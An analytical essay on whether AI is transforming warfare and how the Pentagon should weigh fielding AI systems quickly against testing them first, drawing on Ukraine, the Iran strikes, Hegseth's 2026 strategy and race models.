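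Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to increase armed forces' demand for judgment and good data, much as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. As AI makes prediction easier, they expect armed forces to make many more predictions, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one.

A made-up example shows why a better model can't replace judgment. Suppose software estimates a probability p that a truck is a missile launcher and not a civilian vehicle. Let V be the value of destroying a launcher and C the harm of hitting civilians. On average, a strike does more good than harm only if:

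p × V > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives p > C / (V + C). If one commander thinks the harm is nine times as great as the benefit, the software's estimate must be above 90%. If another thinks it is 99 times as great, the estimate must be above 99%. An estimate of 95% therefore justifies a strike for the first commander but not the second. More images might improve the estimate, but they cannot determine how much the civilians' lives matter. The law of war also forbids some attacks whatever the result of this calculation.

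An officer who sees ten trucks a day can think about each one. With a thousand a day, the force needs more officers or a rule that covers every case. A single rule works when the cases are alike and people can say in advance what they want. Otherwise, more decisions fall to junior staff who know the local situation. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine the difficulty of judgment with the supply of data to show where automation should work:

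| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Attacking anything that enters a closed area of sea belongs in the top right. The order is simple, but the drone may have very little information about the ship in front of it.

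The enemy can also change which category a task belongs to. If AI gets good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will change the problem, poison the data or try to divide the people making the judgments. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars to be longer and less decisive.

They developed this argument before frontier models could draft military plans, so machines may now be able to handle some work that once looked like difficult judgment. But someone must still accept any value a model proposes for C. A bigger limitation is that the argument does not imply war will stay the same. A targeting staff could shrink from 2,000 people to 20 without contradicting the theory if most of them had been moving data around. A greater need for judgment also doesn't guarantee that armed forces will provide it. They could process ten times as many targets with the same number of reviewers, which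 would leave a tenth of the attention for each target.

### The Shadow and the Apache

Another group of sceptics accepts that AI could transform war but doubts that most armed forces can reorganise to use it. Steckler draws on Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who argues in his "adoption-capacity theory" that how fast an organisation adopts a technology depends on its ability to change as well as its money. Steckler also draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who thinks the advantage goes to countries that can spread a technology widely. Ding calls the assumption that it comes from inventing the technology the "innovation fallacy".

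Steckler identifies eight barriers to that spread in the US military: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He notes that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. His more serious example is the RQ-7 Shadow, a surveillance drone that the Army paired with Apache attack helicopters. Steckler served in one of the squadrons that tried the pairing.

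In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force had already teamed Apache helicopters with several kinds of drones, and it kept changing its equipment and methods. Its commander said the pairing raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army experimented with a narrower version, in which the Shadow drone helped the helicopter crew observe. The Army saw this pairing only as a stopgap after giving up its old scout helicopters.

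The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its poor integration with the cockpit added work for crews who were already busy. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler blames a culture that promoted people for reporting success and gave junior leaders few ways to report failure. His own squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing Apaches with Shadows.

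A former operator told Steckler that infantry units had valued the Shadow drone as a source of intelligence, while aviation units saw "just a liability". Its usefulness therefore depended heavily on which unit had it and what that unit wanted from it. The Shadow was also an ageing aircraft in a job it was not built for, and a better drone might have succeeded in the same organisation. AI played no obvious part in the failure, so the case is a warning about adoption but not evidence about AI.

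Steckler expects a war for survival to remove many of the barriers. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small attack drones, but accepted them when troops at the front needed them. So diffusion theory is partly a prediction about timing, and the delay could be short for an army that is losing.

### Pilots and cables in Ukraine

Ukraine still needs many drone pilots, which suggests that AI has not yet transformed drone warfare. It trained more than 50,000 in 2025 and was still recruiting. Steckler reports that every uncrewed system there needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Soldiers told him that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. One analyst he cites attributes at least 80% of a mission's success to the pilot's skill.

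Ukrainian units also rely increasingly on fibre-optic cable, which defeats jamming without any AI. Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. If cheap onboard autonomy worked well enough, fewer units would trail a cable across a battlefield.

AI is hard to run on small drones because they can carry little weight and power. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30% worse on such portable hardware than their laboratory versions. Drones also struggle to tell a working vehicle from a wreck. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, which sells AI guidance for drones, called the state of swarming "overstated". By September, AI could help drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not fully replace the operator, according to УНН's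 *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

But partial autonomy can matter a great deal. Steckler cites a 2025 CSIS report finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, getting 100 drones to their targets would take about 125 to 143 launches instead of 500 to 1,000. The strikes remained imprecise, so the gain in destroyed targets must be smaller, but this is still the best evidence against the view that AI has added little in Ukraine.

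### Faster strikes on Iran

Steckler finds that America's fast, AI-assisted strikes on Iran did not bring strategic success. He compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the huge numbers of sorties flown and bombs dropped were a poor measure of progress.

The comparison is a useful warning about strike counts. It is weaker as evidence that AI has not changed war, because an army with a truly new way of fighting can still lose if its government chooses aims that no amount of bombing will achieve. The campaign suggests that the speed of targeting was not the main obstacle to the United States achieving its goals. Iran's cheap attack drones also caused serious trouble for American and allied air defences.

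### The case for waiting

In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, compares today's drones to early muskets. He thinks sceptics are judging a new method by its first version, though he doesn't claim that drones make tanks or artillery redundant. He counts a change as a revolution when established doctrine stops producing the results armies expect, and he thinks this has happened to air superiority. A force can now control the sky at the height where jets fly and still leave its soldiers exposed to drones a few hundred metres up.

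Zagorodnyuk also says that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's personnel and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. If these figures are accurate, drone units cause at least 16 times as many casualties per person as the rest of the force. But infantry and artillery help hold the line that keeps drone crews safe, so the crews don't deserve all the credit for those casualties.

His argument does not depend much on AI. He calls fully autonomous weapons immature and says that much of the intelligence behind drone warfare is still human. He also thinks the current changes favour the defender, so one of the main findings of Calcara and colleagues, that drones do not help attackers, would not count against his version of the revolution.

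Autonomy appears to be improving. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (October 2026) describes growing use of AI-guided drones and suggests that jamming may become less effective. A Radio Svoboda report, Мартищенко's *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), includes an account of AI spotting a target from a kilometre away when the pilot might not see it. Neither shows how often the drones hit the right target. LB.ua also discusses decoys as a countermeasure, so the cycle of adaptation that Biddle describes may shift from jamming radios to fooling cameras.

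The musket comparison also supports the sceptics. Salinas and LeVay note that handguns appeared in Europe in the mid-14th century but reshaped armies only after a very long period of experimentation. Both sides can therefore accept that drones are at an early stage, but they disagree about whether an army should rebuild itself now, before it knows which version will last.

### Telling revolution from evolution

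Salinas and LeVay point out that, in the drone era, large forces have not yet met on the move, before either side has dug in. Such a battle between two well-led armies with effective air forces would be the most useful test of their argument. If drones quickly pinned both armies down, Russia's poor manoeuvring could no longer explain the stalemate in Ukraine. If one army broke through by hunting down drone crews and their launch sites, Salinas and LeVay would look right.

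Casualties per hundred drones would be a better measure of adaptation than total casualties. Biddle's account would fit a rate that rose and then fell as troops learned to hide. If the rate kept climbing even when troops were dispersed and well hidden, those old protections would be failing.

Even that would not show that AI was responsible. Stronger evidence would be an army that trained far fewer pilots per drone and stopped buying fibre-optic cable because it no longer needed them. For targeting, researchers would have to count everyone who collects data, checks targets and answers for mistakes, as well as the 20 people at the screens. If that total fell sharply without a rise in errors, it would cast serious doubt on Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction.

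Changes in doctrine are most informative when an army has alternatives. Ukraine turned to drones partly because it lacked aircraft and infantry. The United States has plenty of both, but a new American manual on drone tactics would still be weak evidence that war itself has changed. The evidence would be much stronger if the US Army's highest-level doctrine stopped assuming that control of the air lets ground forces move freely.

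## The case for fielding quickly and learning in use

Supporters of fast fielding mainly argue that a force learns what a system is good for by giving it to the people who will use it, and that while officials study and approve the system, the force has neither the system nor the lessons from using it. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI changes war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this view Pentagon policy in January 2026, and President Donald Trump extended much of it to the intelligence agencies in June.

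### Hegseth's AI strategy

In the six-page AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for making a system pursue what people intend, but here it could mean agreement between departments. He also does not estimate the risk of either delay or imperfect alignment.

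He told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers to make the newest models deployable within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. He did not specify what requirements a model must meet in those 30 days. The Pentagon had previously spent months on security testing before it approved ChatGPT even for unclassified work.

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning the Pentagon's own rules. His list of obstacles includes contracting, hiring, data sharing, and testing and certification. The board cannot waive an act of Congress, so it cannot excuse a major weapon programme from operational testing before full production. But a lot of AI software falls outside the testing law for major programmes, and there the Pentagon's own rules, such as Directive 3000.09, matter more. In *The AI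 Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for programme managers, Courtney discusses the 30-day requirement alongside the binding rules in the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

The most visible part of the strategy is its seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge tries out new ways of fighting with AI, including drone swarms, and Agent Network builds AI agents for planning and targeting. Ender's Foundry works on simulation, Open Arsenal on turning technical intelligence into weapons faster, and Project Grant on deterrence. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are for office work. Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month. Hegseth wanted military users to first demonstrate each project within six months.

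He told the CDAO to measure how fast the projects deploy, how much people use the results, and how they affect missions. These measures will largely decide future funding. None of them directly counts errors, although a good measure of mission effect would have to include errors. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, so officers now have a budgetary reason to use tools they doubt.

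### What happened to the July demonstrations

The six-month deadline passed on 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry, who call the removal of many old barriers long overdue, wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the status of the projects. Their account is too sweeping.

Swarm Forge, at least, seems to have held a demonstration on time. The CDAO chose 25 companies for an event at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 22–26 June, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. Lockheed Martin (2026) later announced that its swarm software had been shown there. The announcement is a supplier's account of its own success. It includes no hit rates or failures and does not specify whether soldiers or company staff ran the drones. According to DefenseScoop (2026), a drone blew up an inflatable tank in an earlier demonstration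 at the same base on 8 January, the day before Hegseth signed the strategy.

The Department of War announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. It promised commanders options "within seconds" and rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding". The launch did not demonstrate these capabilities, and the first targeting agents are expected only "within the first year", according to a CDAO web page. GenAI.mil was already in wide use when Agent Network launched.

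There is much less public information about the other four. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told Congress in May that all seven projects had started, and offered to brief members on the details. In November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Experts then urged the office to tell the public more, as it used to, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). At least one of the seven projects has held a demonstration, but public evidence does not show that all of them have.

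Hegseth's approach depends on people learning from failure. The Army kept its Shadow drones for years partly because units had few ways to report that the drones didn't work. The new projects started quickly, but without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the people running them are also learning quickly.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced an earlier memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds that Trump kept the Biden administration's language on human accountability but dropped several layers of review before deployment.

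Under adoption, one of the policy's four "pillars", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make frontier models available "without delay". Under adaptation, they should use commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers. Under accountability, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties.

The remaining pillar, assurance, requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A robust system maintains its performance when circumstances change, even outside the conditions its designers intended. That is difficult for a camera that may have to work despite snow, smoke or cardboard disguises. But Trump's memorandum set no maximum failure rate or minimum test score, so an official could not reject a system based on the memorandum alone.

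Assurance here also means ensuring that no company can switch off or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. This concern has more to do with the Pentagon's contract disputes with AI companies than with testing, since a targeting model that its supplier cannot disable may still misidentify a school.

Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump put no office in charge of assurance and provided no money for it. They are right about the money but only partly right about responsibility, because the memorandum gives the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to write an assurance strategy and standard testing methods. It does not specify who will check each system against them. The 30-day rule for new models, which Kane and Chaudhry also attribute to the memorandum, comes from Hegseth's strategy.

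The 120 days ended on 3 October, so officials had orders to supply new models without delay about four months before the standard methods for testing them were due. Testing capacity is also short. In May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry find no matching growth in the staff or facilities that evaluate them. The Pentagon had also cut DOT&E, its independent testing office, the year before. Kane and Chaudhry warn that haste could backfire, because operators who run into unexplained failures will stop using the system.

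### What a force learns by using a system

The best official argument for early fielding comes from Maven's history. In *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the CDAO's chief recalls that older programmes kept soldiers away from developers and too often delivered equipment that was out of date or solved the wrong problem. Maven's engineers were right that software could pick out objects of interest in drone video, but this didn't help enough while analysts still had to move information between disconnected systems. Once the team recognised this, it sent engineers to work alongside military users, study how they did their jobs and build tools to fit. The software could have scored well in a laboratory test of its accuracy without the test revealing this problem.

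Stanley overstates his case when he tells Congress that the war with Iran has settled whether Maven works. His evidence is a fourfold rise in users, an eightfold rise in daily use of AI data, and much faster targeting. He says in one passage that targeting times fell from days to seconds and in another that they fell from weeks to hours, perhaps because he means different steps. He gives no error rate. People might use a tool more because it is good or because their commanders have ordered them to move faster.

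Ukraine offers better evidence for fielding quickly. It used to take one to two years to approve new equipment, and it cut that to as little as two weeks. Suppose that Russian jamming changes every six weeks. A drone designed to beat today's jamming would work well for at most about four weeks if approval took two weeks, but if approval took a year, the jamming would have changed eight times before the drone was approved.

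Two weeks is the fastest approval time, not the average, and no public comparison shows that quickly approved drones perform better than others. Approval also means less in Ukraine than it would in the United States, because crews do much of the selection afterwards by spending their points on the equipment they want. If a new drone is useless, a few units lose some points and order something else.

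The Pentagon has borrowed part of this approach through its Drone Dominance programme, in which companies compete in events called Gauntlets. After the second Gauntlet, it planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Such a competition is itself a test, so the military can buy drones quickly without buying them untested.

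Supporters also regard combat as the best test, since operational testers can only imitate it. But combat gives much better information about some systems than others. A drone pilot usually sees within minutes whether the drone reached its target, but a targeting staff may never learn who was inside a building it recommended for attack. It also gets little information about targets its software missed. Militaries also learn mostly about the enemy they are fighting. The United States learned a good deal about Iran's defences in 2026, but it cannot assume that Chinese forces would jam, hide or deceive in the same way.

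Early use can correct exaggerated hopes for AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that early results in the American services have in some cases fallen short of the hype. Such findings are useful if the services act on them.

The most serious argument for speed is that people die while useful tools go unused. CSIS figures for AI-assisted navigation in Ukraine suggest that if a brigade launched 1,000 drones a month, 500 to 700 fewer would reach their targets each month without the software. Some of those drones might have stopped an assault. Officials who fear blame have a reason to delay, because investigators look into accidents with new weapons but seldom into the deaths of soldiers who were waiting for one. Leaders in Hegseth's Pentagon may now have the opposite incentive, since they report every month on how fast they deploy.

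### Racing China

Hegseth and Stanley both justify speed by pointing to rivals, above all China. Stanley told Congress that experts estimate Chinese state investment in energy and computing for AI at $150–300 billion in recent decades, against tens of billions in coordinated federal investment. This comparison leaves out most American spending, since by his own account private companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. He also says that American forces excel at adoption and fielding, which makes it harder to argue that they are about to lose the race because they adopt AI too slowly.

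Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, make a more careful case. Radha Plumb once ran the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who developed adoption-capacity theory. They think widespread use will decide the contest with China, but they reject the idea that speed and responsible use conflict. Their example is a command-and-control programme in which military users worked directly with developers. It produced a first usable version in 18 months and spread worldwide six months later. They call its tools "validated", so the example supports testing during development and then expanding fast, but not skipping the tests.

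Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how a race can make everyone less safe in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model first released in 2013. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then avoids disaster with probability s.

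A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

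s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

Rearranging gives s ≤ Δ / e, so Δ / e is the highest safety level the leader will choose. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 1, meaning a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two, which raises the danger. Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

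Hegseth's strategy describes the United States as already in the lead. In this model, a leader has some room for safety, and more room the further ahead it is. The model supports haste only if the race is close or losing would be terrible.

The model was also built for a different problem, a single race with one winner and a disaster that harms every team equally. Armed forces adopt AI repeatedly, and a faulty targeting system mostly harms the force that relies on it and the people it strikes by mistake. So a country that skips its tests might fall behind a more careful rival. The model fits better where both sides share the danger, such as when two autonomous forces could misread each other and start a war.

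Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Army Ranger, doubted that "arms race" was the right term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like computers than missiles, and that military spending on it was too small to fit the usual definition. The spending argument is weaker now that the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $112.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI-enabled command and control. But Scharre also worried that fear of falling behind would lead armed forces to cut testing short, which the race model also predicts.

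*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviews dozens of journal articles by Chinese military writers. The writers complained of poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing, and some doubted that commanders could trust systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Officers may exaggerate such problems to get funding, and most of the articles came out before language models were widely available. Still, the articles suggest that China faces the same choice between fielding AI quickly and first proving that it is reliable.

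More recent evidence shows China buying and experimenting with military AI. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Like the American targeting figures, this claim covers speed but not accuracy. The tenders also don't show whether units received tools that work. This evidence shows that China is serious about military AI, but not how much the United States would lose by testing for an extra month.

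### A break-even rule

A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, shows what the two sides need to estimate. Field a system now if:

monthly benefit × months of delay > fall in failure probability × loss from failure

A force should field a system now if the benefit it would forgo by waiting is greater than the average loss that testing would prevent. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 2 units a month, and six months of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 0.3 to 0.1. The force forgoes 2 × 6 = 12 units by waiting. If a failure would mean a loss of 20 units, testing prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the force should field the system now. If a failure would mean a loss of 100, testing prevents an average loss of 20, and the force should wait. The two options are equal when a failure would mean a loss of 60.

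Someone still has to value lives, money and military advantage on a single scale, and testing cannot settle how. But the rule shows when the arguments for speed are strongest. Suppose a failure would mean a loss of 100. If tests are so unlike combat that they reduce the chance of failure only from 0.3 to 0.28, they reduce the expected loss by just 2, and fielding quickly is clearly better. If instead users would notice a failure in time to halve the loss, testing reduces the expected loss by 10, and fielding quickly is slightly better. This second case is what people mean when they say a force can learn in use, and it holds only if users do notice failures in time.

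The same rule weakens the case for installing every new language model within 30 days. A unit waiting for an update usually still has the previous version, so it loses only the difference in benefit between the two. If that difference is worth 0.5 a month, a six-month delay loses a benefit of 3, and testing is worthwhile even when the harm from a failure would be only 20.

Giving the system to only a tenth of the force cuts both the benefit and the expected loss to about a tenth, so if the loss outweighs the benefit at full scale, it still does in a small trial. Such a trial is worth the risk when the force learns enough from it to protect the other nine-tenths.

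### Why drones and targeting software differ

A cheap drone that a pilot aims at an armoured vehicle is a good candidate for early fielding. If its guidance fails, the crew usually loses a drone and a chance to hit the vehicle. The crew sees the failure quickly and can switch to another model. A long test might use up most of the time before the enemy finds a countermeasure.

A drone's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do once it chooses its own targets. A $500 drone that attacks an ambulance does far more than $500 of damage. Drones that share software are also more likely to fail together. If 60,000 drones run the same program, an enemy who finds one way to fool it may be able to fool them all on the same day. A commander can accept losing one attritable drone, or a hundred, but perhaps not the whole stock at once.

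With targeting software, the potential loss is usually higher and users get worse feedback. Maven has more than 50,000 users, so a single fault can affect many commands before anyone traces it. If 1% of 13,000 targets were wrong, 130 strikes would be mistaken, and the people best placed to report them might be dead or on the enemy's side. The benefit can also be very large, so waiting is not always the better choice under the rule.

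The case for fielding quickly can also be stronger for some parts of a program than for others. A trained officer can check software that ranks aircraft by fuel and distance against known figures in seconds, but when software wrongly labels a building as a military headquarters, the mistake may be invisible to everyone in the operations room. A force could reasonably field the aircraft-ranking tool this month and run the building classifier in the background, comparing its labels with what analysts find, before letting it influence a strike.

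## The case for proving systems before relying on them

Many people who want stronger testing also want the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly. They complain that the time saved by limited testing is wasted when a system arrives early but then fails or sits unused.

In *Building Trust Through Testing* (2020), Flournoy, Chefitz and Haines argued that better testing would raise trust in machine learning and so speed up its deployment. Michèle Flournoy had been under secretary of defence, and Avril Haines became director of national intelligence a few months after it was published. At the paper's launch, Flournoy said the Pentagon's testing system did not suit AI, and Haines asked whether high standards could promote innovation rather than stifle it, according to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*.

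*The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) argues that cutting tests can, paradoxically, slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they don't know. Schmidt and Guertin had both run DOT&E and wrote after Hegseth cut it, so they had relevant experience and a stake in the office's reputation. In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry applied the same reasoning to frontier models.

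### Four ways haste can backfire

A system that reaches troops too early may fail in combat, harm civilians or friendly forces, lose its users' trust, or have a flaw that the enemy finds first. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Investigators can blame a combat failure on thin testing only if they can show that a practical test would have revealed the fault. Weapons can also fail after long testing, as the Fire Scout's accidents showed. A list of failures among hurried systems therefore proves little without comparing them with systems that were tested longer and fought in similar conditions. There seems to be no such public comparison for military AI. A test can also miss faults that appear only when a system has to work with other equipment. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), writing with the engineer John Robert in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing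 Dilemma*, warn that a drone can pass its own tests and then fail to link up with a Navy ship.

When a strike kills civilians or friendly troops, investigators need a record of what the software showed, what the operator did with it and what other intelligence was available. Otherwise they can't tell a software error from an outdated database or a hurried decision. Kane and Chaudhry note that the evidence so far on an American strike on an Iranian school points to old intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Testing the model alone might not have prevented the strike. They also note that the Patriot missile system had been tested for decades when it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Long testing is not enough if it doesn't show how crews behave when the system is wrong.

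Usage logs can show that operators have stopped using a system, but not why. A military service could find out by giving a test report to some units and not others, then comparing how much they use the system.

Flaws that an enemy discovers are the hardest to study, because the enemy has every reason to hide the discovery until it can use it. Steckler cites reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting data and exploiting weaknesses in algorithms. Flournoy wanted the Pentagon to invest in red-teaming, in which a force's own specialists attack a system as an enemy would. Investigators would need evidence that a red team could have found a flaw in time to show that haste was to blame for it, because no red team can anticipate every trick that an enemy invents later.

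### Does testing make people use a system?

If troops leave untested systems idle, delaying a system to test it can increase its total use. Suppose that 40 out of 100 units would use a new tool without test results, and 90 would use it once it had passed a six-month test. Over two years, the force would get 40 × 24 = 960 unit-months of use by fielding the tool at once, and 90 × 18 = 1,620 by testing it first. In this example, testing first produces more use if the tool stays useful for more than 10.8 months.

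The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many units would use the tool without the test. If 80 would, it takes 54 months for the extra use to make up for the use lost during testing. If the supplier replaces the tool every four months, a six-month test never makes up for that loss. The trust argument therefore applies much better to a ship's combat system than to a language model, unless the test is very short.

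The idea that testing builds trust has wide support. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also treats justified confidence as a way to win users over. But neither Schmidt and Guertin nor Kane and Chaudhry give figures on how much testing raises use, and recent American experience doesn't fit their warning well. More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil in one week of 2026. The number of Maven users quadrupled even though it was less accurate than human analysts at identifying objects in the latest public test, from 2024. People may have adopted these tools for reasons other than trust, including pressure from commanders, but distrust has not obviously kept them away.

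Excessive trust may be the bigger danger, and Schmidt and Guertin warn of it too. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testers, recommends testing for "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how well a system performs. By that standard, testing should lead operators to rely less on a weak system, and it speeds up adoption only when a system passes.

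The Shadow drone is an example of the other outcome. One company commander told Steckler that units left their Shadows behind because they had "more reliable and lethal" surveillance aircraft. Those crews knew the Shadow well, and a test report would not have changed their minds. But a candid report might have persuaded the Army to end the programme years earlier.

### The warship captain's decision

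Steckler reports, from an October 2025 interview with one unnamed Navy officer, that a captain put off an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis. The delay seems to be a clear example of a lack of trust, but Steckler does not identify the ship or say what the software did, whether anyone had tested it, or how long the captain waited.

Whether testing would have changed the decision depends on what the captain was unsure about. If the captain doubted that the software could handle Houthi missiles, a trial against similar targets might have settled the question, but a general test score probably would not have. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) quotes a Navy official who called the Red Sea one of the hardest places in the world for radar because of its atmosphere. The Navy was also adjusting its systems to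 look for the speeds and other characteristics of the weapons it faced there.

If the captain instead wondered how the crew should respond to the AI's output, the crew needed training and doctrine, which is how Steckler explains the delay. If the captain was worried about changing any software in the middle of a fight, a quick way to restore the old version would have been the most useful reassurance. Testers might also have found that the update was not ready, in which case better evidence would have lengthened the delay.

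The Navy generally made changes quickly during this campaign. Its forces used a rapid feedback loop 55 times in 15 months to update tactics and software, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). That is about once every eight days. Something about this update, perhaps the AI, seems to have made the captain more cautious than usual. The ship presumably still had its existing software, so waiting may have done little harm. The captain also followed the advice of supporters of testing by declining to rely on a system without good grounds for confidence. The story is a reason to give captains better evidence and training, but it doesn't show that testing would have got the software installed sooner.

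Some crews go to war before testing is finished. In March 2026 USS Pinckney fought in the war with Iran, becoming the first destroyer to enter combat with a major new package of upgrades. Fabey reports in *As upgraded DDG conducts combat against Iran, Pentagon calls for more testing* that the Pentagon was meanwhile calling for more testing of the improved Aegis, the combat system that connects a warship's radar to its weapons. US Central Command released video of the ship firing a Tomahawk, a missile used against land targets. The launch shows that the ship could fight, but it provides little evidence of how the upgraded system would cope with a mass air attack.

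Forces may have to fight before testing is finished, and a late system can be as deadly as a faulty one. Steckler notes that hundreds of American soldiers and marines died because mine-resistant vehicles were supplied years late, though he doesn't blame testing for that delay. A commander who has to use a partly tested system is still better off knowing the results of the tests that were completed.

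### What testing costs

Testing took an average of 21% of development costs for fixed-wing military aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons*, a 2004 study by the research organisation RAND. The full cost was higher, because these figures exclude tests of individual components and the overhead of running government test sites. RAND found no clear trend over the previous 20 to 30 years. Simulation and better instruments seemed to make individual tests cheaper, but the aircraft and missiles grew more complex and needed more tests.

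Cutting test costs by a given percentage saves a smaller percentage of a programme's development cost. In 2004 the head of the US Navy set a goal of reducing test costs by 20%, according to CNA, a research centre that works for the Navy. On an average aircraft programme, this would save about 4% of the development cost. RAND observed that most testing comes late, when a programme may already be behind schedule and over budget, so managers are tempted to cut it to recover time and money.

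A paper summarised by ICEAA (2026), an association of cost analysts, finds that decision-makers commonly neglect testing even though it significantly affects cost growth. The effect may arise because tests are expensive to run or because they reveal faults that are expensive to fix. Skipping tests saves the cost of running them but leaves the faults in place.

RAND's percentages are a poor guide to the cost of testing language models, because AI companies build their models mainly for commercial customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that cost is no longer the main constraint. According to ARI's *The New Iron Triangle*, the Pentagon pays leading AI companies nearly $200 million each for a year of service, and has chosen speed and capability at the expense of reliability. Spending another 15% of one such contract on testing would provide $30 million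 for evaluators, computing power and realistic data. The Pentagon may find it harder to hire enough qualified people than to fund the testing.

### Matching the test to the harm

Flournoy and her colleagues wanted a testing framework based on risk. Steckler would let users test cheap, narrow systems in the field and reserve long evaluations for complex ones. Speaking of the cheap systems, a Ukrainian soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That approach suits cheap drones whose pilots can see them fail.

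Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes three levels of certification:

| Use of the AI | Proposed check | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Office work, such as summarising documents | Automated security scans and performance benchmarks | 72 hours |
| Mission support, such as intelligence analysis and logistics | A short review by one service of a model that another has certified | 15 days |
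| Autonomous weapons, targeting and combat systems | A full assurance case, meaning a structured argument backed by test evidence | No fixed limit |

The two faster routes would fit within Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models. The 15-day review depends on the original certification being sound and on the services accepting each other's work. Courtney writes that the Navy is not currently required even to review the Air Force's evidence for a model it wants to adapt.

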